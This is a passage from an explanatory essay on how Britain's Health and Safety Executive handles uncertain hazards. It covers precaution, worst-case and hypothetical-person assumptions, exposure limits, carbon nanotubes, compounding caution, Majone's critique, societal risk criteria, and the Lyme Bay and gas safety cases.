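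The Court of Appeal revised that position in 2011, in appeals by Tangerine, a sweet manufacturer, and Veolia, a waste company. It accepted that foreseeability helps to determine whether a material risk exists. In *Sweet tangerine*, McManus and Balysz (2011) explained that the general risk, such as a worker being crushed in a machine, has to be foreseeable, but the precise way the accident happens does not. They doubted that the change would matter in practice in most cases. Lord Justice Hughes also said that employers have a duty "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". But Veal, whose firm acted in the appeals, wrote in *Controlled risks* that employers need do nothing about wholly unforeseeable risks.

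These limits could make it difficult to use the general duties against a harm supported only by theory, because an employer could tell the jury that the risk was hypothetical. HSE would be in a stronger position if it proposed specific regulations, and R2P2 gives the need to deal consistently with new hazards as one reason for doing so.

### Precaution and ordinary caution

HSE describes its approach as "inherently precautionary", even when it does not invoke the precautionary principle. For example, it builds safety factors into limits for toxic substances, especially when the data come from animals. It gives more weight to consequences when a hazard could affect future generations or cause severe harm. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of no risk, although it accepts that a thorough search that keeps finding nothing may be informative.

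ILGRA says the precautionary principle is "narrower than 'being cautionary'". It thinks the principle applies only when scientific uncertainty is a significant factor and there is good reason to expect harm. It classes safety factors for chemicals, like the over-engineering of bridges, as "other drivers for caution". Regulators may also be cautious because people dread a hazard, or because it is new, threatens children, or has benefits that do not justify it. ILGRA and HSE differ partly in vocabulary, since HSE also distinguishes invoking the principle from its other precautionary practices.

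ILGRA gives a chemical plant that handles well-known flammable or toxic products as an example of a hazard to which the precautionary principle does not apply, because engineers understand how such a plant can explode or leak. Regulators are cautious anyway, because the neighbours have not chosen the risk, an accident could be very serious, and people dread it. The usual methods of estimating the risk around a plant also tend to overstate it. HSE would reach much the same result for the operator by requiring good practice, applying the gross disproportion test and giving extra weight to the possibility of a major explosion in a built-up area.

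ILGRA and HSE both see a place for the precautionary principle with genetically modified organisms. ILGRA groups genetic modification with BSE as a subject on which science could not yet give conclusive answers about the nature and extent of the risks. HSE cites the release of such organisms as a case where the possible severity of the harm matters more than its probability. But genetic modification alone does not satisfy the test. A microbe derived from a dangerous pathogen could pass by analogy. An organism would fail if nobody could describe how it might cause harm, although under ILGRA's scheme its novelty could still be a reason for caution.

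HSE attributes the high standard of control on these organisms partly to societal concerns. Regulations in 2000 required laboratories to apply 14 accepted principles of good microbiological practice and workplace safety.

ILGRA's distinction is most useful when new evidence arrives. If a control exists because scientists do not know whether an organism is harmful, the regulator should reconsider it once research answers the question. But studies of flammability would not change the reason for a chemical plant's safety margin if the margin exists because the neighbours never agreed to the risk. Calling both controls precautionary makes it harder to see which one better evidence could justify removing.

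Other writers call the first kind of control precaution and the second prevention. *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* (2025) associates prevention with harms that have a clear cause or a quantifiable probability. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (2026) gives smoking as an example. Nobody can say whether a particular smoker will develop lung cancer, but the link is well established across the population, so discouraging smoking is prevention. By the same reasoning, controls on chemical plants are prevention, even though nobody can predict which plant will explode.

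### Hazards nobody has thought of

A hazard that nobody has thought of cannot pass HSE's test, because there is no evidence, analogy or theory to support it. Wide consultation makes it more likely that somebody will think of the hazard, but HSE has no grounds to act until somebody does. HSE does consider some very unlikely events, such as a severe earthquake at a major industrial site, because they could trigger a catastrophe. But an earthquake is a familiar danger with a low probability, which is much easier to deal with than a hazard nobody has thought of.

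Lowering the threshold would not help much. *The Idea of Precaution*, which concerns new biotechnologies in the environment, examines the view that a duty of precaution exists even when all anyone knows about the probability of damage is that it is above zero. This view would require precaution in more cases than HSE's test does, but someone would still have to identify the possible damage before the duty could apply.

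Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, has developed a different way of classifying incomplete knowledge. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* explains that he separates knowledge of the possible outcomes from knowledge of how likely they are. This produces four conditions:

| | Outcomes well understood | Outcomes unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods well understood** | Risk | Ambiguity |
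| **Likelihoods poorly understood** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Familiar engineered components are a typical case of risk, because they fail often enough for engineers to calculate a rate. Rare events and changing conditions produce uncertainty. HSE's list leaves out ambiguity. For example, two people might agree that genes from a modified crop will almost certainly spread to wild plants, but disagree about whether that counts as harm. More research on the likelihood would not settle their argument, and neither would HSE's test, because its second condition is about scientific uncertainty. HSE does recognise such disputes elsewhere in R2P2, where it observes that people may reject a technically good risk assessment if they do not share the values behind its assumptions, as happened over the plan to sink the Brent Spar oil platform at sea.

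The two schemes are closer on ignorance. R2P2 includes a diagram that plots uncertainty about likelihood against uncertainty about consequences, with an arrow towards ignorance in the corner where both are greatest. Stirling's table also places ignorance where both are greatest. But the diagram fits poorly with HSE's own definition of ignorance as unawareness, because an analyst can only place a hazard on the diagram after thinking of it.

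Stirling's classification is also a warning against reducing every problem to a single figure. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* argues that risk calculations can produce very different results under different assumptions, so interested parties have a strong incentive to choose the assumptions that give the number they want.

Stirling would apply precaution much earlier than HSE. *Framing ‘fracking’* describes his view that the possibility of a concern is enough to justify letting a wide range of people question a technology and compare it with alternatives. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* similarly treats precaution as a way of deliberating about risks by examining the values and starting assumptions behind an assessment. A low threshold is easier to defend here because the immediate result is more scrutiny, which is far less burdensome than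 a ban and might reveal a hazard that specialists had missed. HSE's wide consultation has a similar purpose, although HSE regards it as part of characterising the issue.

The case for demanding some evidence is stronger when precaution would lead to a restriction. *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station Radiofrequency Exposures* reports that an expert group convened by UNESCO and its commission on the ethics of science concluded that the grounds for concern must be "plausible or tenable". The group did not want anxiety alone to trigger the principle. HSE likewise warns that regulating in response to concerns that prove to be passing shifts in public values "carries heavy penalties".

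Another reason to require a plausible account of the harm is that restrictions can have unforeseen effects too. HSE notes that banning one solvent may increase the use of a more hazardous one. If the bare possibility of an unknown harm were enough to ban the first solvent, it would also be enough to ban the replacement. A plausible account of the harm gives the regulator a basis for choosing between them.

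HSE's test does not protect the first people injured by a hazard that nobody had imagined. They may still get some protection from controls that HSE required for other reasons. A sealed laboratory that keeps in a suspected pathogen will also keep in one that nobody suspects, and a factory that uses less of a chemical reduces its unknown effects along with the known ones. ILGRA considers it better, wherever practicable, to avoid a hazard through substitution or careful design than to add safeguards afterwards, particularly when estimates of the risk are very uncertain.

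## Choosing a scenario: worst-case and conservative assumptions

When a hazard passes HSE's two-part test for precaution, HSE assesses the risk using "credible scenarios". Each scenario is a set of assumptions about what could happen, which HSE treats as true for the assessment. The choice of scenario can largely determine the decision. For example, a regulator who assumes that a new chemical causes cancer will control it much more strictly than one who assumes that it irritates the skin.

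### What HSE assumes as uncertainty grows

HSE explains its choice of assumptions with the R2P2 diagram that has ignorance in its bottom right corner. Uncertainty about likelihood increases down the page, and uncertainty about consequences from left to right. In the top left corner, where both are small, assessors use conventional risk assessment and can test their assumptions. Further from that corner, they rely increasingly on cautious assumptions that nobody can test.

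Towards the bottom of the page, people know what the harm would be but not how likely it is. For example, an engineer might know how far the blast from a new type of tank would reach, but have no failure records for estimating how often such tanks burst. At the very bottom, HSE assumes that the event will happen and considers only its consequences, so it would choose controls as though the tank were going to burst.

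Towards the right, the effects themselves become unclear. For example, workers might breathe in a new dust every day without anyone knowing what it does to their lungs. HSE then assigns "putative" consequences to the hazard, meaning harms that it supposes for the assessment. It can also draw on past experience of the same general type of hazard.

HSE treats the assumption that an event will happen as a way of choosing controls, not as a forecast. Comparing the resulting risk with HSE's annual limits on the risk of death would make no sense, because a fatal accident with a probability of 1 would exceed them all.

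### How severe a case to assume

When the science is uncertain, HSE lets the severity of the scenario vary with how much the assessors know, rather than always assuming the worst. The scenarios it mentions range from a "most likely" worst case to a "worst case possible", though it defines neither phrase. At a site that stores chlorine, the first might be a hose breaking during a delivery, and the second a full tank bursting while the wind blows towards a school. The less the assessors know about the tank, the more reason they have to plan for the second.

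ILGRA expects departments to consider several scenarios, including, where possible, the most likely and the worst. This range is wider than HSE's, which starts with a kind of worst case. The most likely scenario might involve no serious harm, and a minister who saw it beside the worst scenario could tell how far the argument for a control depended on the worst happening.

ILGRA says the assumptions should err on the side of caution, which usually means giving more weight to the consequences than to the likelihood, especially when the harm would be irreversible. But it also says departments should temper this bias by keeping their assumptions proportionate, and consistent with those they make elsewhere. It offers no formula for this and leaves the choice to judgement in each case.

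ILGRA's guidance would have required the officials who relied on the Southwood report to keep considering its warning about BSE as well as its reassurance.

HSE admits that an assessment based on scenarios is narrower than a full one, but thinks this may not matter much if assessors choose scenarios that reflect what could really happen.

### Hypothetical persons

HSE also builds caution into assessments of hazards that it understands well. One method is to calculate the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard. For a chemical that causes harm after long exposure, this person is often a healthy worker who spends exactly 40 hours a week at work.

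HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical person because assessing every real worker separately would take too long, and the results would be hard to combine into a general rule. This approach also lets HSE assess a hazard before anyone is near it. And it stops an employer from arguing that a process needs no further controls because regularly dismissing and replacing workers keeps each one's exposure low.

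For the radiation risk to people living near a nuclear site, HSE uses three hypothetical persons. Its examples are:

- a child who is always at home in the nearest house, for direct radiation from normal operation;
- someone who regularly eats the greatest plausible quantity of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges;
- someone who stays at the point of highest dose throughout an accidental release, in the weather that causes the greatest exposure.

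HSE gives these hypothetical people the habits that would produce the "highest realistically conceivable" doses. "Realistically" rules out some extremes, such as a person who eats nothing but local fish. The operator also has to justify each hypothetical person, given the plant and its surroundings.

Using a hypothetical person in a risk assessment is cautious only if real people face no greater risk than that person would. A limit designed for a healthy worker may not protect a pregnant one, so HSE usually needs several hypothetical persons. It also checks whether the people exposed fit these profiles. If they do not, HSE may require stricter measures.

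HSE uses the same method when it advises councils on new housing near chemical plants. It advises against most significant housing developments if the hypothetical resident's annual risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds if the risk would be below 1 in a million. Between those figures, it looks more closely at how many residents there would be, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be exposed. It applies somewhat different criteria to schools, hospitals and old people's homes.

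### Safety factors and exposure limits

For toxic substances, the usual starting point is the highest exposure at which studies have found no harmful effect. Advisers then divide this figure by safety factors, which are larger if the data are poor, the possible effect is severe, or the evidence comes from animals. Suppose rats show no harm at 100 milligrams per cubic metre of air. With a factor of 10 for applying rat data to people and 5 for poor data, the limit for workers would be 2 milligrams per cubic metre.

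This only works if the substance has a threshold, a level of exposure below which it does no harm. In 2001 Great Britain therefore had two types of limit on the amount of a substance in workplace air.

| | Occupational exposure standard | Maximum exposure limit |
|---|---|---|
| Typical substance | Has a threshold | Can cause cancer or asthma, with no identifiable threshold |
| Basis for the level | The no-effect level, divided by safety factors | What is reasonably practicable in the work where control is hardest |
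| Employer's duty | Keep to the standard, and correct any excess as soon as reasonably practicable | Never exceed the limit, and go as far below it as reasonably practicable |
| Place in HSE's framework | Near or inside the broadly acceptable region | Boundary between the tolerable and unacceptable regions |

A scientific committee decided whether a substance could have an exposure standard. If it could not, a second committee considered what the exposure level should be, weighing the risk to health against the cost and effort of control. Both committees included representatives of employers and employees.

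So the limits for the more dangerous substances depended partly on what industry could achieve. A maximum exposure limit did not mark a safe level, and workers' protection depended heavily on the employer's duty to reduce exposure below it. HSE could rarely say how many deaths a given exposure would cause. One exception was chrysotile (white asbestos), for which scientists had estimated how the risk of fatal lung cancer rises with exposure. In 2005 a single type of limit, the workplace exposure limit, replaced the two earlier types.

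In its example of a credible scenario, HSE assumes that exposure to a suspected carcinogen will cause cancer. This brings the chemical under a very stringent control regime while scientists are still unsure. The assumption is not an estimate of how many cancers a particular exposure would cause, so HSE still has to decide how strict the controls should be.

Strict control need not mean a ban. HSE rarely bans even proven carcinogens. One exception is 2-naphthylamine, which regulations banned in 1967. It is a potent carcinogen that turns directly from a solid into a vapour, and HSE did not think any control measure could contain it reliably.

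### Carbon nanotubes

HSE's advice on carbon nanotubes, which are minute tubes of carbon, illustrates how it handles a material whose effects on people nobody yet knows. In March 2009 HSE issued an information sheet for people who make or handle nanotubes, and Nanowerk's *UK body cautions about carbon nanotubes* (2009) reproduces its text.

HSE was worried because some nanotubes resemble asbestos fibres in that they are long and thin and persist in the lungs of laboratory animals. Asbestos causes lung scarring, lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs or abdomen. Nobody knew whether inhaled nanotubes could do the same.

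In an experiment published in 2008, researchers at the University of Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes, asbestos fibres and carbon black into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long, straight nanotubes with several layers of carbon, like long asbestos fibres, caused marked inflammation and small nodules of cells. Short asbestos fibres, short or tangled nanotubes and tiny particles of carbon black caused little or no inflammation. This suggested that the long, thin shape was responsible, so the analogy with asbestos rested on more than a likeness in appearance.

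The experiment did not show that nanotubes cause cancer, or that inhaled nanotubes would reach the same tissue. SHP's *Shrinking certainty* reports that one of the researchers, Ken Donaldson, said scientists were "a long way from saying" that any form of nanotube causes mesothelioma. HSE acknowledged that the finding applied only to long, thin nanotubes, but advised a precautionary approach to all carbon nanotubes unless there was sound, documented evidence about the hazards of inhaling them.

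HSE advised employers to avoid using nanotubes if they could. Otherwise it expected them to:

- enclose the process as far as possible, and keep the material damp so that less of it becomes airborne;
- do every task, including packing waste, in a ducted fume cupboard with a high-efficiency filter or under other effective extraction;
- limit the quantity of material, the number of workers and the time they spend with it;
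- keep respirators for emergencies, and only as an addition to the other controls;
- double-bag the waste for disposal, preferably by high-temperature incineration.

Suppliers were to tell customers that the material contained nanotubes, and HSE suggested a label warning that the substance was "not yet fully tested". HSE also considered ductless fume cupboards unsuitable. Safety guidance from the University of Edinburgh explains that containment equipment has to be about as good as equipment for containing a gas, because nanoparticles spread rapidly through the air and escape through small gaps.

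None of these controls depends on knowing what dose is dangerous. That was useful because, according to the University of Nottingham, nanoparticles had no specific workplace exposure limits, and safety data for larger particles of the same substance could not be relied on. HSE's scenario was also much less severe than the worst one available. HSE let people go on working with nanotubes under strict controls, whereas Britain bans the supply and use of asbestos with very few exceptions.

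HSE replaced its advice with broader guidance, *Using nanomaterials at work* (2013). *Using nanomaterials at work* covers all manufactured nanomaterials and points out where nanotubes and other persistent, long, thin materials need different treatment. Northern Ireland's regulator, HSENI, advises employers to keep a record of everyone who works with nanomaterials. If a disease appears decades later, investigators can at least find out who was exposed.

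Later evidence has strengthened the analogy with asbestos. TURI's *Comparison of endpoints of concern for current HHS to Carbon Nanotubes* summarises a 2019 study in which researchers put one variety of multi-walled nanotube into rats' lungs through the windpipe, and some of the rats developed mesothelioma. This is closer to workplace exposure than injection into the abdomen, though it still differs from breathing in dust. The result supports HSE's assumption for that variety, but provides little evidence about short or tangled nanotubes. Nanotubes also differ from asbestos chemically, and certain enzymes can break them down.

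### How caution compounds

Caution can build up when an assessor multiplies several cautious estimates together. Suppose the harm from a dust is the product of three things: how much of it is in the air, what fraction reaches the lungs, and how much damage each milligram does. For each one, the assessor chooses a value at the 95th percentile, so there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the true value is higher. The chance that the true harm is higher than the product of these values is much smaller than 1 in 20.

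The calculation is simple if the three quantities are independent, equally uncertain and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Multiplying the quantities adds their logarithms. If each logarithm has a standard deviation of σ, its 95th percentile is 1.645σ above the median, and three such values add up to 4.935σ. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √3σ, or about 1.73σ. The assessor's answer is therefore 4.935 ÷ 1.73, or about 2.85, standard deviations above the median. This is roughly the 99.8th percentile, so the chance that the true harm is greater is about 1 in 460 instead of 1 in 20.

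The table extends the example to other numbers of factors, assuming each cautious value is ten times the median (the middle value). The last two columns are multiples of the median harm.

| Number of factors | Percentile of the result | Cautious values multiplied together | True 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 99th | 100 | 26 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1,000 | 54 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 100,000 | 172 |

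With three factors, the assessor overstates the 95th percentile almost twentyfold, although each choice looked moderate. Different specialists may have made the three choices, in which case nobody decided that the final answer should be so cautious. One remedy is to combine the full range of values for each factor and decide only at the end how much caution to apply. Sensitivity analysis, which HSE recommends, is less useful here if the analyst varies only one input at a time, because this does not show how cautious the combination is. ILGRA asks departments to disclose any safety factors already built into an assessment, which would at least warn a minister against adding another margin.

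HSE's nuclear example avoids some of the compounding by keeping its three people separate, rather than combining them into one child who lives beside the fence, eats the most contaminated food and stands in the path of every release. But it still combines two extremes for the third person, who stands in the worst place in the worst weather.

The arithmetic has limits. Factors that rise and fall together cancel out less, and if they move in perfect step, the product stays at the 95th percentile. The assessor also has to know the percentiles, which is unlikely for a hazard that meets HSE's test for precaution. And a mistaken assumption, such as officials' assumption about how much infected feed could give a cow BSE, can outweigh a generous safety margin.

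### Severe accidents dismissed as "non credible"

Companies with dangerous sites have often made the opposite mistake and left out the worst accidents. Regulations of 1984 required operators of major chemical sites to send HSE a safety report that identified possible major accidents. According to Welsh's *Assessment of the Predictive Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports*, one of the main failings of the first reports was that operators ignored unlikely accidents with severe consequences. They often called these accidents "non credible" without justification.

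Some of the optimism was harder to spot. Operators assumed that automatic shutdown systems would always work and that staff would always respond correctly, so the accidents they described were short and small. Because the reports left out severe accidents, they also lacked information needed for emergency plans and for warning the public. Many of the companies had done detailed work on the risks, including numerical estimates, but had left it out of their reports. Welsh, who worked in HSE's major hazards unit, found that most reports had reached a satisfactory standard on these points by the time of their nine-year reviews.

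For the regulations that followed in 1999, HSE and the environment agencies drew up criteria that required operators to include the worst cases and justify any exclusions. An operator could begin with the worst event and, if its consequences were trivial, stop there. If they were significant, the operator had to examine a representative range of accidents. Welsh gives the example of a toxic gas plant where a leak from a hole smaller than 10 millimetres would not harm anyone on or off the site. The operator could exclude these leaks, but had to consider whether one might trigger a larger accident and whether people might later build houses closer to the plant.

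Finding the worst case also takes some knowledge of how an accident develops. A fire in a warehouse of toxic materials is most dangerous to people outside when the wind is high, so inspectors might first check whether the operator had considered high wind. They would also question any claim that a worker could close a valve by hand less than 20 minutes after the automatic system had failed.

HSE was aware that assumptions can also be too cautious. R2P2 reports the argument that decisions may rest on worst cases "bearing little resemblance to reality", which exaggerate the risk, alarm the public and lead to disproportionate spending. The argument is about rules that give everyone a right to a fixed level of protection, not about precaution. But a regulator who chooses an unrealistic scenario for a poorly understood hazard will face the same problems.

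### Majone's criticism of worst-case reasoning

In *What Price Safety?* (2002), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone makes a more general case against this kind of reasoning. He was criticising the precautionary principle as the European Commission interpreted it, but much of his argument also applies to HSE's scenarios.

One of Majone's objections is that caution has no natural stopping point. A toxicologist who does not know whether a chemical has a safe threshold can assume that it has none. That still leaves many possible curves relating dose to harm, some more cautious than others. The toxicologist can also rely on results from the most sensitive species, then the most sensitive strain of that species, then the most sensitive animal. Majone concludes that it is difficult to be consistently cautious without always demanding zero exposure.

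The maximum exposure limits of 2001 are a partial answer. HSE's advisers assumed that some carcinogens had no safe threshold, but they did not demand zero exposure. They based the limit on what employers could reasonably achieve and required employers to reduce exposure further where they could. This gave the process a stopping point that depended on technology and cost as well as toxicology.

Majone's other main objection is that the precautionary principle resembles minimax, a decision rule that selects the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. He thinks both concentrate on losses and neglect probabilities. He illustrates the problem with two examples, in which the losses could be deaths from a toxic substance.

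| | Loss if event 1 happens | Loss if event 2 happens |
|---|---|---|
| First example, option A | 10 | 0 |
| First example, option B | 1 | 1 |
| Second example, option A | 1.1 | 0 |
| Second example, option B | 1 | 1 |

Minimax selects option B in both examples. Majone would instead multiply each loss by its probability and choose the option with the lower total. In the first example, this favours A if the probability of event 1 is below 10%. In the second, it favours A if that probability is below about 91%, whereas choosing B means accepting a certain loss of 1 to avoid a possible loss of 1.1.

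HSE's defenders might reply that the probabilities are unknown. Majone answers that someone who has no idea which event will happen should treat them all as equally likely. In the first example that would support precaution, since option A would have an expected loss of 5 and option B a loss of 1. But the answer depends on how people describe the possibilities. If someone divides event 2 into ten harmless variations, the probability of event 1 falls to 1 in 11. The expected loss from option A then falls to about 0.9, and A becomes the better choice, although nobody has learned anything new about the hazard.

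A better reply is that neither HSE nor ILGRA recommends minimax. ILGRA advises departments to consider the most likely scenario as well as the worst, and to keep their response proportionate. Someone following that advice in Majone's second example could reject option B without knowing the exact probabilities, because it reduces the loss very little in the worst case and increases it by a full unit in the other.

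Majone also points out that people who know nothing about the probabilities cannot call one outcome the "most likely". He was criticising the Commission's wording, but HSE and ILGRA use the same phrase. However, HSE's test for precaution does not require complete ignorance, and people can often rank possibilities without putting numbers on them. An engineer may be sure that a hose is more likely to break than a tank is to burst, without knowing how often either happens.

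Majone accepts that the principle can be useful when the possible loss has no upper bound, because nobody can then calculate an expected loss. He gives serious and irreversible damage as an example, but irreversible losses are not always unbounded. A worker's death from cancer is irreversible, and regulators routinely include such deaths in their calculations. HSE's test covers any serious harm, so it applies to many hazards that Majone would leave to ordinary decision theory. His criticism has more force for those hazards, and HSE needs good reasons for the scenario it chooses.

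A plausible account of how the harm would happen can provide such reasons and show where they stop applying. HSE was concerned about nanotubes because of their shape and persistence in the lungs. It therefore gave the same advice for other long, thin, persistent fibres of similar size, but said the Edinburgh finding did not apply to nanoparticles of other shapes.

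## Societal concerns as a reason to regulate

A credible scenario describes how a hazard could injure people. HSE also considers how the public and Parliament would react if the scenario came true, so it sometimes controls a hazard more strictly than the expected number of deaths would justify.

In R2P2, "societal concerns" are the threats from hazards that affect society as a whole and could damage the institutions responsible for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government of the day. HSE's typical examples are nuclear power, rail travel and genetic modification. "Societal risk" is the part of these concerns that comes from possible multiple deaths in a single event. A chemical works that might explode and kill 100 neighbours poses a societal risk, whereas a genetically modified crop might raise societal concerns even if nobody expects it to kill many people at once.

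Deaths in many separate accidents can be a reason to regulate, even though they are not societal risk in this sense, however large the total. HSE's example is the rule that construction workers must wear hard hats. Each worker's chance of a head injury might seem too small or too familiar to worry about, but a great many workers run the same risk.

### What makes people concerned

HSE lists four features that hazards of this kind often share:

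- they could kill many people;
- it is difficult to judge intuitively how great the threat is;
- vulnerable people, such as children, are exposed to them;
- some groups or generations bear more of the risk, while others get more of the benefit.

HSE's 1992 paper on nuclear power illustrates the last of these with a dam. People living near the dam bear the risk, while people further away share the benefits. The paper also mentions a suggestion that people tolerate the idea of sudden death from electricity at home, which then killed about 40 people a year, more readily than the idea of an insidious hazard such as poisoning. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a personal paper by Holmes, an HSE official, also includes dread among the main influences on how society sees a risk.

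Familiar hazards that people choose for their own benefit, and that harm one person at a time, do not usually raise societal concerns. The authorities may still regulate them, and HSE gives the example of bungee jumping, where regulation is meant only to avoid putting people at risk needlessly.

Societal concerns and scientific uncertainty are separate reasons for strict control, and public worry alone does not satisfy HSE's test for precaution.

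HSE also worries that public confidence in the safety arrangements could collapse after a disaster, even if the accident had been extremely unlikely and the arrangements were very good. People might then distrust the regulator and the Government as well as the company.

A loss of trust in a regulator can put people in danger, so the regulator has reason to treat damage to its own reputation as a harm worth preventing, even if doing so can look self-serving. After the Government's reassurances about beef proved wrong in 1996, people were less willing to believe official statements about other risks, and some of those statements may have been warnings they needed. HSE describes decisions about hazards of this kind as "intensely political". It sees the main question as how much society should spend on controlling the hazard, given everything society would suffer if the worst happened.

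### How the concerns affect HSE's decisions

The vertical scale of the tolerability triangle represents both the risk to individuals and societal concerns. Most workplace hazards raise few societal concerns, so HSE can usually place them by individual risk alone. But a hazard that poses little risk to any one person can still be high in the triangle if it raises strong concerns. HSE has no formula for combining the two. It says there is no agreement, for instance, on how to weigh a child's death against an elderly person's, or how much worse it is to die of a dreaded disease such as cancer.

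HSE also gives more weight to a hazard's consequences, relative to their likelihood, if the hazard is likely to raise societal concerns. According to Holmes, these concerns could even influence whether HSE assumed a "most likely" worst case or the worst case possible, but R2P2 bases that choice on how uncertain the assessors are. R2P2's rule seems safer, because public fear could otherwise lead assessors to assume a more severe accident than they had reason to expect.

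The clearest effect is on the kind of rule that HSE proposes. It considers the options in this order:

1. relying on the general duties in the 1974 Act and the regulations on managing health and safety;
2. issuing guidance;
3. issuing an Approved Code of Practice;
4. making regulations that set goals but leave the method to the duty holder;
5. making regulations that prescribe specific measures;
6. making "process" regulations, under which the duty holder must notify HSE of the hazard, submit a safety case or obtain a licence.

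HSE lists reasons why each of the first four options might not be enough, and societal concerns appear in every list. Process regulations are generally a last resort because they take a lot of resources to run. Holmes gives nuclear power, genetically modified organisms and offshore oil as examples of activities where operators must send HSE detailed proposals and a risk assessment.

HSE believes that stricter rules can often calm the public by showing that someone is controlling the risk, and gives this as one reason it rarely has to consider a ban. HSE's *Provision of public assurance that major hazards are properly controlled* offers some support for this view. Participants in the research wanted frequent inspections by independent experts, including unannounced visits, and penalties for operators who broke the rules. They were generally confident in HSE's existing methods after hearing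 them explained.

### The 50-death criterion

HSE has set a numerical limit for only one type of societal concern, the risk of many deaths in one accident. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as all of one company's chemical plant on a site, a cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE intended it particularly for hazards that society has some choice about accepting, such as a chemical works that continues to operate beside a housing estate.

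A separate limit is necessary because individual risk can be very low when many people share it. Suppose 10,000 people live near a chemical works and are equally exposed to an accident that would kill 50 of them and has a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Each resident's annual risk of dying in it is 1/5,000 × 50/10,000, or 1 in a million. That is on the boundary of the broadly acceptable region for individual risk, but the accident is at the limit of the societal risk HSE would tolerate.

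HSE developed the criterion with frequency-number curves, or FN-curves. To draw one, an analyst lists the possible accidents at a site and estimates how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. For each number of deaths N, the analyst adds up the frequencies of the accidents that would kill at least N people and plots the total against N. The curve never rises as N increases, because raising N can only remove accidents from the total.

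R2P2 states the limit only for 50 deaths and refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend it to other numbers. One simple method is to make the limit ten times stricter for ten times as many deaths. A regulator that is especially averse to large disasters might make it a hundred times stricter instead. The table applies both methods to an imaginary site with three possible accidents, with all frequencies given per year.

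| Accident | Deaths | Frequency | Frequency of at least this many deaths | Limit if ten times stricter | Limit if a hundred times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 877 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| Fire | 40 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 7,143 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Explosion | 200 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

The site meets HSE's stated criterion, because only the explosion would kill 50 or more people and its frequency is well below 1 in 5,000. It also passes at every point under the first method, but under the second the explosion is more than three times too frequent. So the published figure leaves open how much worse society considers one accident with 200 deaths than four accidents with 50 each.

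The figure of 1 in 5,000 came from a political judgement about Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where a group of hazardous industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the risk that a major accident posed to the surrounding population, and after some improvements ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on the level of risk they had accepted. The Health and Safety Commission's advisory committee on dangerous substances later endorsed the limit for transporting such substances.

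This origin gives the number some democratic authority, but it also limits where HSE can use it. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE also does not use the criterion when advising councils on new housing near chemical plants. Refusing permission for new houses costs relatively little, while making an existing estate safer can be expensive, so HSE can be stricter about new houses.

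HSE acknowledged that FN-curves have drawbacks, and in 2001 it was reviewing some of its criteria for multiple deaths. It kept using the curves because it had few alternatives and could use them to compare industrial accidents with natural disasters. They are least useful for hazards that scientists understand poorly, because an analyst cannot plot a curve without estimating both how often accidents would happen and how many people they would kill.

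### Lyme Bay and the licensing of adventure activities

In March 1993 four teenagers from a Plymouth school died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, off the south coast of England. A jury later convicted the company that ran their activity centre, and its managing director, of manslaughter. At ministers' request, the Health and Safety Commission consulted the public on a plan to license commercial providers of certain caving, climbing and water sports.

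The Commission conceded in its consultation document that the historic risk of death was low. It also noted that the government normally reserved licensing for activities that could endanger large numbers of people if managed badly, such as making explosives, running nuclear installations and some work with asbestos. R2P2 puts the risk of death at about one in 750,000 outings for white-water canoeing, one in 320,000 climbs for rock climbing and one in 200,000 dives for scuba diving. These figures cover different periods between 1995 and 2001 and are not specific to children on organised courses, so they give only a rough idea of the risk.

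Respondents to the consultation wanted licensing anyway. HSE thought this was because society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that help young people develop through challenges they would not otherwise meet. Parliament passed an Act on activity centres in 1995, and the licensing regulations came into force in April 1996. HSE uses the case to show that societal concerns can sometimes outweigh both individual risk and the balance of costs and benefits.

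Of HSE's four features, only the youth of the victims clearly applied. Canoeing was not likely to kill dozens of people at once, and anyone can understand the danger of drowning. Another argument for licensing does not depend on public alarm. Parents who book a course cannot easily tell whether the instructors are competent or the equipment is adequate, and a licence shows that an inspector has checked. The criminal law punished the company after the deaths, but it had not given parents that information beforehand.

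In 2010 Lord Young, reviewing health and safety law for the government, recommended abolishing the licensing authority and replacing licences with a code of practice. Ministers accepted this, but the legislation stayed in force and HSE continued to license providers. The number of lives the scheme has saved is hard to estimate, because deaths were so rare before it began that a later fall could easily be due to chance.

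### Gas safety

HSE responded much more lightly to societal concerns about gas. The average risk to the public from gas incidents in the late 1990s was 1 in 1,510,000 a year, or about 38 deaths a year across Great Britain. HSE still publicised the need for annual servicing and pursued landlords who neglected safety checks. It says societal concerns about these landlords in effect overrode the low average risk.

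Part of the problem was that an average can hide a much higher risk to some people. Suppose that half of the 38 deaths occurred among the 1% of people in the worst-maintained homes. Their annual risk would be about 1 in 30,000, well above the broadly acceptable boundary. HSE could then justify strict enforcement by the risk to those tenants, without mentioning society's reaction. Societal concern adds the sense that it is unfair for tenants to face a danger because a landlord wants to save the price of a check.

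### Vagueness, double counting and public alarm

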